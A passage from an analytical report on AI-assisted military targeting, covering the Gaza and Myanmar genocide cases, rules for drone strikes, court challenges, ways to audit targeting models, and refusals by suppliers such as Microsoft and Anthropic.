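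A state can also break the law when no individual is guilty of a crime. It is responsible for what its army does, and failing to take feasible precautions violates the law of war even if every officer acted in good faith.

### The dispute over Gaza

In September 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on the Palestinian territories found that Israel had committed four of the five genocidal acts in Gaza: killing, causing serious harm, imposing destructive conditions of life and preventing births. The commission relied on statements by Israeli leaders and on conduct that included blocking food and medicine and destroying health care, and concluded that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference. In 2024 it had found that Israel had committed extermination and had persecuted Palestinian men and boys on grounds of gender. Israel rejected the genocide report as "distorted and false." It says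 it is fighting Hamas, not the Palestinian people, and that it follows the law of war.

The commission is not a court, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to conclude", is lower than the ICJ's. But the ICJ may still give weight to the commission's work. Milanovic notes that in the Myanmar case, the judges relied on a UN fact-finding mission that used a similar standard, treating it with some caution but considering its methods rigorous.

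South Africa brought its genocide case against Israel at the ICJ in December 2023. The court issued urgent orders in 2024 to protect Palestinians while the case continues, without deciding whether genocide was taking place. According to Amnesty International's *South Africa ICJ Submission Must Spur States to Press Israel* (2026), South Africa has since given the court evidence that Israel violated those orders. A judgment is years away, as South Africa's next written arguments are due in November 2027 and Israel's in May 2029, according to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026).

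Nicaragua has brought a related case accusing Germany of "facilitating genocide" by supporting Israel. In September 2026 Germany asked the judges to dismiss it for lack of jurisdiction (AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case*, 2026).

The International Criminal Court issued warrants in November 2024 for Prime Minister Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, his former defense minister. The alleged crimes include persecution, murder, starvation as a method of warfare and attacks on civilians, but not genocide. The judges did not find that the prosecution's material met all the elements of extermination, and they could make findings on only two incidents of intentional attacks on civilians. This shows how hard it is for outsiders to prove what an attacker believed about a target.

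Legal experts interviewed by Chabin for *Israel should be concerned by the ICJ's genocide ruling on Myanmar* (2026) warned that the court's broader approach to intent could complicate Israel's defense. The ICJ held that a killing can be a genocidal act even if the law of war allowed it, so Israel can no longer fully answer the charge by arguing that it complied with that law. Compliance may still matter as evidence of what the army intended. Lizaveta Tarasevich explains in *Awful but Lawful* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the judges in the Croatian case treated casualties far beyond military necessity as one of the most important signs of intent.

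The cases also differ in a major way. Milanovic observes that most of the victims in Myanmar were already in the army's power, while most deaths in Gaza resulted from the fighting. Israel can therefore offer a military explanation for many individual strikes, which Myanmar could not do for shooting captured villagers. The comparison of neighboring villages would also not help much in Gaza, because almost everyone there is Palestinian.

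Some scholars see the targeting software itself as part of a genocide. Radeljić defines "genocide by algorithm" as warfare in which states delegate killing decisions to opaque computer systems, and argues that automation lets the states deny intent. Radeljić also quotes Qandeel and Topak (2025), who describe a "genocidal surveillant assemblage" that uses advanced technology "to target Palestinians as a group." Their argument concerns decades of surveillance and what they call Israel's settler-colonial project, and Lavender is only a recent part of that history.

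These phrases describe how surveillance can make mass killing easier, but they are a poor guide to legal intent. Software cannot intend to destroy anyone, so a court would have to find that intent in people. Scoring nearly everyone in Gaza is weak evidence of such intent, since any army looking for fighters without uniforms might do the same, as the NSA did in Pakistan when it was only looking for couriers. Kahn and colleagues' reading of how Israel used Lavender suggests Israel made a decision about risk, and even Ben Daniel attributes the intent to Israel's leaders, not the software.

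How officers reportedly used the list is stronger evidence of genocidal intent than the software. Skipping checks, bombing men at home and accepting many civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter suggest great disregard for Palestinian lives. But officers may also have made these choices to save time and bombs. In the genocide case, the choices would count mainly alongside leaders' statements and the restrictions on food and medical care.

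Records from the software, such as training labels, changes to the cut-off and messages about known errors, could help either side. They might show that officers tried to keep civilians off the list, or that they added people they did not believe were fighters. The ICJ can ask Israel for such records, but it cannot force a state to hand them over.

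## Legal rules and courts: what has restrained targeting in practice

Genocide rulings come years after the killing. Other rules are meant to stop armies from attacking the wrong people, and these should be judged by what armies did under them rather than by how strict they sound. Researchers have measured this for very few rules, and the one they have studied most is an order that an American president gave his own government.

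### The near-certainty standard

In May 2013 President Obama announced four conditions for drone strikes outside war zones. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed near certainty that they had identified the target and that no civilian would be killed or injured. Under President Bush the standard had been reasonable certainty, which allowed for some civilian deaths.

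Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, tried to measure the rule's effect in Pakistan using strike records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Officials told them that the government had started applying the rule about two years before the speech, and a statistical search for sudden changes in the data pointed to July 2011. The researchers fitted one trend line to the months before that date and another to the months after it, then measured the gap between the lines at that date. If nothing else changed abruptly then, the gap is the effect of the rule.

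They estimate that the rule saved about 12 civilian lives a month, or two per strike. To get a total, they ran a simulation that gave the later strikes the death tolls of Obama's earlier ones, and concluded that the rule had averted 320 deaths. Their data, which use the midpoint between high and low counts, can be split into three periods:

| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per strike | Civilian share of deaths |
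|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 | 27% |
| July 2011 to the speech | 106 | 83 | 0.8 | 12% |
| After the speech | 61 | 7 | 0.1 | 2% |

The fall is large, but it's hard to say how much of it the rule caused. Under the study's most cautious error calculation, none of its six main results is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers also chose July 2011 partly because deaths fell then, so a drop at that date is weaker evidence than it looks. The strike on the jirga, which killed 38 non-combatants by the villagers' account, came only four months earlier and could have substantially raised the "before" line.

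Other things changed around the same time. American troops began leaving Afghanistan in July 2011, which reduced the need for strikes to protect them. Many senior militants were dead, the survivors had learned not to gather, and drone technology was improving. Raman and colleagues reply that neither the number of strikes nor the number of combatants killed changed abruptly in July 2011. They wanted to compare the results with Afghanistan, where the rule did not apply, but lacked the data.

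The lawyer Jameel Jaffer argued that the stricter rules had an effect "only at the margins." Modern War Institute's *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes* responds that critics like Jaffer wrongly assume the rule began with the speech. But deaths per strike fell again after the speech, and a separate analysis, CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, also found a sharp improvement in 2013. Officials most likely tightened the rule gradually, and it probably saved many lives, though 320 is too exact a figure. If the rule was already in full force in 2011, strikes that officials were nearly certain would harm no civilians still killed about 83 of them in under two years.

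Reprieve, a human rights group, cites media reports that Obama secretly made an exception for Pakistan and let signature strikes continue there after 2013. In January 2015 a strike there killed two hostages, an American and an Italian aid worker. The CIA had not known they were present. Open Society Foundations' *The Human Cost of Secret U.S. Drone Strikes in Yemen* describes evidence, from Yemeni researchers who visited strike sites, that civilians kept dying in Yemen after Obama's 2013 speech.

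The researchers' study says such restraint requires trade-offs that often put friendly forces at greater risk, but their later article says "no such trade-off exists." The article cites the absence of terrorist attacks from Pakistan that reached the American homeland, which leaves out the risk to troops in Afghanistan. The military disadvantage of restraint also depends on what the strikes achieve. *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of U.S. Targeted Killing* (Blank, 2023) reports that most studies suggest targeted killing has no discernible effect or even a negative one, though they often set a high bar for success.

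Donald Trump loosened the standard in 2017. When the Biden administration reviewed his rules, it found that some kept the near-certainty standard for women and children but required only reasonable certainty for adult men. Biden restored the stricter standard in 2022, and Trump's second administration loosened the rules again. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets.

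Turse reports, using Airwars' count, that American strikes on Yemen's Houthi government killed at least 224 civilians in 52 days in the spring of 2025, about as many as in the previous 23 years. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed in all its operations that year, excluding the boat strikes (CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026)). Neither number isolates the effect of looser rules, because this campaign was much bigger than the earlier strikes on Al Qaeda. The United States had carried out about three strikes a month in Pakistan under the near-certainty standard, but nobody has tried that standard at the pace of the Iran war.

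### Restrictive orders in Afghanistan

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded international forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses. Troops under fire from a compound were to withdraw if they safely could, instead of calling in a bomb. McChrystal limited night raids in early 2010, and his successor, David Petraeus, kept the main restrictions. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths throughout:

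| Civilian deaths | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From air strikes | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| From all Afghan government and international operations | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| From insurgents | 1,160 | 1,630 | 2,080 |

Deaths from air strikes fell by more than two-thirds while the war was getting worse, so a lull in the fighting cannot explain the change. There was no comparison group, and other reforms took place in the same years. Still, the evidence that this order worked is stronger than the evidence for most rules, because deaths fell most in the kind of operation it restricted.

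Many soldiers thought the orders were getting them killed. McChrystal also wanted to honor troops for "courageous restraint," and Raman and colleagues write that this initiative failed because it saved civilians but led to more American casualties. American deaths roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, but so did the number of American troops, which makes it hard to blame the orders for most of the increase.

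The United States relaxed its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan in 2017, letting aircraft attack the Taliban even when no friendly troops were nearby. Civilian deaths from American and Afghan air strikes rose from 250 in 2016 to 700 in 2019. American aircraft dropped more than five times as many weapons in 2019 as in 2016, so the looser rules seem to have increased civilian deaths mainly by allowing more bombing, not by raising the number of deaths per bomb.

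The orders therefore held under heavy military pressure for as long as commanders wanted them. It probably helped that they restricted a specific act, bombing a house, which a superior could check afterward, whereas the near-certainty standard depends on what officials believe. The equivalent of McChrystal's order for a scoring system would be a ban on attacking anyone at home based on a score.

### The Israeli Supreme Court's conditions

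In December 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled on a petition against the killing of militants in the West Bank and Gaza. It neither approved nor banned the practice. The judges treated militants as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. They held that a person who belongs to an armed group and only rests between attacks remains unprotected during those rests.

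The court then required the army to have well-founded information about who the person is and what the person has done, and barred it from killing someone it could reasonably arrest. The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. After each strike, an independent inquiry must examine whether the army identified the right person.

Doubts about compliance with the ruling arose well before the Gaza war. In 2008 the newspaper *Haaretz* published leaked documents suggesting that commanders had approved killing wanted men in the West Bank whom soldiers might have arrested. The attorney general found nothing unlawful. But the officers who described Lavender said that adding a man to the list in those years required individual evidence and a legal adviser's approval. The ruling may have encouraged this care, although such care is also easier when an army is hunting only a few dozen commanders.

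If those officers are right, which the Israeli military disputes, the military stopped meeting the first condition in October 2023, when a 20-second check replaced the examination of evidence. The condition on arrest mattered less, because Israeli troops did not control Gaza at the start of the war and the court had accepted that arrest is not always possible. There is no public sign that anyone carried out an independent inquiry after each of the thousands of strikes.

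The conditions thus restrained the army, at best, only until it wanted far more targets. The court had left the army to apply them and could step in only if someone brought a petition with enough evidence. No Israeli court is known to have examined Lavender.

### Suing from the kill list

American courts have not ruled on whether a particular person belongs on a targeting list. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen and Al Qaeda propagandist in Yemen, sued to stop the government from killing his son. A federal judge ruled that the father had no right to sue on his son's behalf and that the targeting decision belonged to the elected branches. An American drone strike killed al-Aulaqi in 2011.

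Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whose phone scored so high in the SKYNET slides, sued in 2017 with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria. In 2018 the judge dismissed Zaidan's claims. The slides showed that the NSA had flagged him, but she thought it was speculation to conclude from this that the government had put him on a list of people to kill. That is a fair reading of the slides, but it leaves people in Zaidan's position almost unable to prove they are on such a list, because the only direct proof is a secret document.

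Kareem's case got further. He said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in 2016, and the judge held that an American citizen was entitled to due process before his government killed him. The government then invoked the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In 2019 the judge agreed that even whether Kareem was a target was secret, and dismissed the case. In 2021 an appeals court threw it out on a different ground, saying that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the missiles were American, because several forces were bombing that part of Syria.

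The secrecy has a real purpose, since a militant who learned he was on the list would hide. But judges could examine the file in private, as they do with some surveillance warrants. So far, the right that the judge recognized in 2018 has not protected anyone from a strike.

### The German ruling on Ramstein

In August 2012 an American strike in Yemen killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family, a policeman and a cleric who had preached against Al Qaeda. The family's lawsuit in the United States failed because judges considered the strike a political question, which courts cannot decide. Relatives also sued Germany, because the United States relays signals to its drones through a satellite station at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany.

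The family won a partial victory in 2019, when a court in Münster ordered the German government to check whether American strikes that used the base complied with international law. A higher court reversed that decision in 2020, and the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint in July 2025.

The Constitutional Court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad. The duty arises if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger that another state will systematically violate international law. The court found no such danger here, partly because it considered the American criteria for choosing targets defensible.

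The ruling changed nothing at Ramstein, but its test could matter for targeting software, which often depends on data links, servers or suppliers in other countries. Plaintiffs would have to show a pattern, such as a high error rate that the army knew about and accepted, because a single mistaken strike would not meet the test. Armies keep their error rates secret. No court has yet applied the test to a scored list.

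### Weapons reviews and the duty to verify

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. It is disputed whether software that only proposes targets counts as any of these. Even if it does, a review before adoption would miss later changes, such as an officer lowering the cut-off or adding clerks to the training data. No government has published a review of Lavender or Maven, so outsiders cannot tell whether such reviews restrain targeting.

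The duty to verify targets applies to every attack, whatever the software is called. Wolf sets out what this duty could require of people other than the final reviewer. An army should first establish what share of the people its software flags are not fighters. If that share is extremely high and reviewers don't correct the errors, using the software may amount to an indiscriminate attack. If the share is lower, the army has to consider whether it could feasibly be reduced.

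Whether a delay to reduce errors is compulsory depends on the initial error rate. Suppose a more complex model would halve the errors in a list of 10,000 people but delay the list by a week. If 20% of the people are there by mistake, the delay spares 1,000 of them and could be compulsory. If only 1% are, it spares 50 and could be optional.

Wolf also warns that if software learns to link an ethnic group with fighters in one war, it may wrongly flag civilians from that group when used in another.

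This is a sensible reading of the law, but nobody has enforced it. No court is known to have ruled on whether an army took feasible precautions when using a scoring system, and a court would need the army's own records to decide what was feasible.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm program

In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul whom the military had mistaken for a terrorist and his associates. A year later the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce such errors, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. It created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, assigned specialists to the regional commands and started building a common database of civilian harm.

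The Defense Department's Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the eleven objectives and partly completed the other four, and was already behind schedule. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024.

Then senior officials proposed major changes to the program. As of April 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced no decision, but the department had already stopped funding the database, which was due to start in October 2025, and the steering committee had stopped meeting. By Turse's account, the center shrank from 40 people to nine, and the team at Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, shrank from ten to one. In May 2026 that command's chief said he knew of only one active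 investigation into civilian casualties, after the use of 13,629 munitions.

Federal law requires the Pentagon to have both the center and a policy on civilian casualties. In May 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal part of these requirements, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with the required policy, and Just Security calls this a violation. The under secretary responsible rejected the Inspector General's call for a plan to ensure compliance.

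Congress had required the center to exist, and a staff of nine arguably meets that requirement, so the law kept the center open but could not keep it working. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration.

Current and former officials told Allam that the program almost certainly would have reduced civilian deaths, but the cuts came before anyone could measure whether it did. A skeptic quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* doubts that a system built for counterinsurgency would be much use in a war with China. The remaining staff have helped develop an AI assistant that cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 percent in one Army exercise, though the speed is useful only if the assessments are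 accurate and commanders read them.

### Rules that stop short of target lists

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, bans some practices that closely resemble behavioral profiling. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling, and nobody may use biometric data to infer a person's race or religion, with narrow exceptions. But the Act's drafters deliberately exempted systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A European army could therefore lawfully score people in ways the Act forbids to police.

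The main UN talks, held in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, concern autonomous weapons. They do not cover Lavender or Maven as long as a person approves each strike, even if the approval takes only 20 seconds. The talks run by consensus, so one state can block an agreement, and no treaty in force specifically restricts autonomous weapons or systems like Lavender and Maven. A separate international debate covers military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), for example, draws on the group's research into the digital tools that Israel used in Gaza. That debate has produced principles and voluntary commitments, but they have not yet stopped a strike.

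The U.S. Congress has come closer to regulating target lists. By July 2026 both chambers had drafted defense bills for 2027 with sections on military AI, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares. The Senate's version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require that commanders be able to supervise and stop the use of force, that operators be trained to question the software, and that the Pentagon keep a record of failures.

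The House version would explicitly extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to decision-support systems, including those that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a defense analyst called this a "big change." House and Senate negotiators usually agree on a common text in December or January, and they may drop any of these sections.

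Even the stricter draft does not address much of what went wrong in the cases so far. Just Security points out that the draft does not limit the pace of strikes or specify how much time a reviewer needs. None of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of a system's potential harm to civilians before the military uses it. The drafts also do not require an army to measure precision or compare errors between communities.

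Hudson proposes a stop rule under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in similar missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approval process. The government would also have to explain publicly what part the software had played. After Minab, the rule could have meant fighting most of the Iran war without Maven. It is meant to impose such limits, which is why the Pentagon would resist it.

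## Technical and organizational safeguards: data limits, checks and supplier refusals

Armies can measure their own errors, and companies can turn down contracts, without a new law. Voluntary safeguards like these are possible at every step from collecting data to launching a strike. Limits on collecting data are the hardest to get around, because nobody can search records that were never collected.

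### Not collecting data, separating it and destroying it

René Carmille, a French army officer who ran the Vichy government's statistical service, never delivered punch-card lists of Jews. A 1941 census form asked people whether they were Jewish, and by most accounts Carmille's staff never punched the answers onto cards. The Germans arrested him in 1944 for resistance work, and he died in Dachau. Historians disagree about how much of this failure to deliver the lists was sabotage, since Carmille had also offered to help process a separate census of Jews. Leaving the answers off the cards could not protect people who were listed in other files. In July 1942, the Paris police used a paper card index from a 1940 census of Jews to arrest about 13,000 people.

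Copies also limited what the Dutch resistance could achieve. In March 1943 a group dressed as policemen drugged the guards at Amsterdam's population register and set the building on fire. Sympathetic firefighters arrived late and soaked the files. The attack destroyed about 15 percent of the records, and the Germans executed 12 of the participants. It probably helped people living under false names, because the police could no longer check every identity card against the original. But deportation trains had already been running for eight months, and the card catalogs of Jews, which were kept in The Hague, were untouched. An office there also held duplicates of identity cards until British aircraft bombed it in April 1944, killing about 60 people.

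Rules on how officials may use data are easier to remove than the data. American law required the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential, but Congress suspended that rule in 1942. The next year the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese descent in the Washington area. Keeping registers in separate offices slows down an official who wants to combine them, but it also cannot stop a government that orders everyone to cooperate.

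Two recent failures involved data that people had provided to get aid or a salary. Starting in 2018, the UN refugee agency and Bangladesh registered Rohingya refugees and took their fingerprints and iris scans. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had given details of at least 830,000 of them to Myanmar, the state they had fled, so that Myanmar could decide who might return. Most of the refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed had not known their data would be shared with Myanmar, though the UN agency says it asked for consent. There is no public evidence that Myanmar used the data to attack anyone.

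In Afghanistan, the Taliban captured American biometric scanners and Afghan government databases in August 2021. The payroll system for the army and police held about half a million records, including the names of recruits' relatives and of the elders who had vouched for them. Nobody has established how many people the Taliban found through these records and devices, since neighbors could also inform on former soldiers. In 2022 German researchers bought a used American scanner online that still held unencrypted fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people. The International Committee of the Red Cross tries to avoid this danger by storing biometric data, where it can, on a card that the person keeps.

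Leaving ethnicity and religion out of a database offers much less protection against behavioral profiling, because a model can infer both from phone records. Deleting those records quickly would help more. If a phone company kept locations for only a week, an army that seized its files could not tell who traveled to another city every other week. But deletion would not work against an intelligence agency that intercepts the data and keeps its own copy.

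### Testing a model without knowing who the fighters are

Once an army has the data and a model, it can test the model in several ways. No test can detect every kind of error, mostly because nobody knows the true status of the people being scored.

| Test | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Hide some known members and see if the model finds them | Whether it finds people like those already known | How many people it wrongly flags |
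| Compare how often it flags each community | Large differences between communities | Whether one community really has more fighters |
| Compare the length of the list with the enemy's strength | A list too long to be mostly right | Errors on a short list |
| Change the village or name in a record | Direct use of that field | Use of proxies that were left unchanged |
| Investigate a random sample of flagged people | Precision, if the evidence is independent | Fighters the model missed |

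The easiest of these tests is to compare the number of names on the list with the enemy's strength. If a group has 10,000 fighters and the list has 50,000 names, precision cannot be higher than 20 percent, even if every fighter is on the list. An army can run the same test for each community. In the earlier invented example, the system flagged 8,360 people in a community with 500 fighters, so at most 6 percent of those flagged could have been fighters, and the true figure was 5 percent. The test depends on an honest estimate of the enemy's strength, because an army that exaggerates it will make its list look more accurate.

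Investigating a sample gives a more direct answer, but reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they confirm 70 percent of the sampled people as fighters. To interpret that result, the army could mix in files on people whose status it already knows, without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers recognize 90 percent of real fighters but also "confirm" half of the non-fighters, the list's true precision is only 50 percent:

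true precision = (share confirmed − share of non-fighters confirmed) / (share of fighters confirmed − share of non-fighters confirmed)

= (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5

The known non-fighters used in the test should resemble the people on the list. Files on vetted aid workers who regularly talk to militants would be a fairer test than files on the army's own clerks, which would be too easy.

A random sample of the whole list can also include too few members of a minority to measure precision for that group. If a community makes up 5 percent of the list, a sample of 300 will include only about 15 of its members. If nine of them are found to be fighters, the precision for that community could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 80 percent. Auditors therefore need a separate sample from each community.

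Fixing the cut-off and the definition of a member in advance prevents an officer who is short of targets from quietly lengthening the list, though it does not make a model more accurate. The definition has to settle awkward cases, such as whether a traffic policeman employed by an armed group counts as a member. Someone who is not responsible for the number of strikes should approve any change.

The army should then take a new sample, concentrating on the people whom the change added. In the hypothetical case where Lavender's list grew from 20,000 to 37,000 names and only half of the new ones were fighters, checking 100 of the new names would have revealed the problem by finding only about 50 fighters, give or take ten. At an hour per file, 13 analysts could do this in a day, so it would be hard to argue that the check was not feasible in a campaign lasting months.

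The IDF says that the Lavender database is "regularly updated and its data verified," but it has not published how it verifies the data or what it found. No army is known to have published the results of any of these tests for a system that scores people.

### Recognizing protected emblems

Testers can check a model's recognition of emblems much more easily, because they know whether a picture contains a red cross and can count the model's mistakes exactly. If the model makes no mistakes in 300 realistic trials, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1 percent.

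The Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognize aid workers or protected emblems, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. The article proposes a pass-or-fail test that software fails if it recommends a strike when an emblem is present. It also recommends that commanders certify that a system can handle the aid groups and civilian conditions where they will use it. Aid workers travel in convoys, use armored vehicles and talk regularly to armed groups, so a model trained mostly on combat could easily mistake them for fighters.

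Just Security also suggests that software may have contributed to strikes on two cars, in Kabul in 2021 and in Lebanon in 2023, by matching people's loading of water jugs to an old car-bomb pattern. This is speculation, since the article acknowledges that outsiders don't know how those targets were selected.

An emblem test would have to include night conditions, as the Israeli strikes on a World Central Kitchen aid convoy in April 2024 show. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the Israeli military said its drone crew could not see the logos at night. A model trained on daylight photographs would also have had difficulty detecting them. *A next generation protective emblem*, an article by researchers at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, examines markings that sensors could detect at frequencies outside visible light. Existing law already allows some of these,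 including radio signals and radar beacons.

Enemies may misuse emblems, and a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack. Software that finds an emblem should therefore stop the proposal and refer it to a person, who can investigate whether either has happened. Emblem recognition would not have saved the school in Minab, which had no reason to display a red cross, and it does not protect a farmer flagged because of his phone calls.

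### Second sources, no-strike lists and logs

A second source can greatly improve a poor list if its errors are independent of the model's. Suppose a list of 1,000 people contains 100 fighters. An informant network that confirms 80 percent of the fighters and 5 percent of the others would leave 80 fighters and 45 others, raising the share of fighters from 10 to 64 percent. An analyst reading the same phone records as the model might also confirm 80 percent of the fighters but half of the others, leaving 80 fighters and 450 others, so only 15 percent of the list would be fighters.

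The IDF's published procedure does not clearly require analysts to check the Gospel's suggestions against independent sources. Analysts must examine the sources behind a suggestion, but they have to consult others only "to the extent additional sources are relevant." An analyst could apparently comply by rereading the intelligence the software used.

Several people watching the same target don't provide independent checks if they all expect to see a terrorist. Before the 2021 Kabul strike, American personnel followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours. Investigators blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. They recommended adding someone to the strike team whose job is to challenge its conclusions.

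No-strike lists are meant to prevent attacks on places that someone in the military already knows are protected. In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without it and mistook the hospital for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the list but did not notice the match. Software could have compared the coordinates with the list almost instantly and held up the strike.

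World Central Kitchen had coordinated its convoy's route with the Israeli military, but the details did not reach the officers who ordered the strikes, which killed seven people. Better software would not have helped unless it had contained those details. A list of protected sites also does not protect them from an attacker who wants to hit them. In Syria, the UN gave the coordinates of hospitals to the warring parties, including Russia, and aircraft still bombed several of those hospitals. A UN inquiry in 2020 found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out some of the attacks, but it did not establish that they had used the list to find the hospitals.

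It is hard to know how often no-strike lists work, because a cancelled strike leaves no damage for journalists to inspect. Armies could publish how many proposed strikes the lists blocked and still keep the locations secret.

Logs make it possible to find out which safeguard failed, though they prevent nothing by themselves. For a scored list, they would have to record each person's score, the model version, the cut-off, which files the reviewer opened and for how long. A copy should go to an office outside the chain of command, so that the people under investigation cannot alter it. Such logs could show that analysts skipped a check, but they could not establish whether someone who was killed had been a fighter.

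Investigators used recordings and radio messages to reconstruct the Kunduz attack almost minute by minute, and the military disciplined 16 people, though none faced criminal charges. By contrast, the military could not determine whether AI had helped select the target of the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. Just Security recommends that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms were involved whenever civilians are harmed, including those that only support a human decision.

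Hudson's proposal to suspend a targeting system after grave civilian harm has a precedent in military aviation. The US military grounded its whole Osprey fleet for about three months after one crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight American airmen. No army is known to have suspended targeting software after it contributed to civilian deaths.

### When suppliers refuse

When an army does not limit its own use of AI, companies can refuse to supply it, but the army can often buy elsewhere. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons and let the contract lapse in 2019. Palantir took over much of the work, and Maven grew. Croxton reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other military systems for analyzing data.

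Google dropped its promise in February 2025. That July the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for AI work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Google's Gemini was already on the Pentagon's general AI portal when OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The protest kept Google out of this kind of work for several years, but there is no sign that it stopped the Pentagon from getting what it wanted.

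In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported in August that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources said the recordings had helped to prepare air strikes. Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the data out before Microsoft acted and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

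The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that Microsoft's restrictions are complicating an American prosecution of a man accused of joining the October 7 attacks, because the case relies on six recordings that prosecutors need to authenticate. The affair also led Microsoft to announce, in June 2026, stricter human-rights checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to אדלסון (2026), in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*. But Microsoft had imposed the restrictions only after journalists revealed what its customer was doing, and it said that it had not looked at the customer's data.

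Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most recent and most bitter over a supplier's refusal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use." On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allowed it to exclude the company from defense contracts. The Iran war began the next day, with Claude still running inside Maven. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the government had demanded that Anthropic keep providing the model for up to six months while other contractors were barred from using it.

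The Pentagon made the designation under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about it. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a California judge called one version "unlawful retaliation." In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

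The Pentagon meanwhile moved the work to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, saying in September that Maven had switched "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief said the replacement had no operational impact. Michael and Palantir have an interest in describing the change as easy, and no independent comparison of the models' performance in Maven is public.

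The dispute had little to do with the main danger of behavioral profiling. Anthropic's two conditions concerned surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and a system that scores foreigners and sends their names to a human for approval is neither. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. If the Pentagon had accepted both conditions, it could still have used Claude to help build a list like Lavender's.

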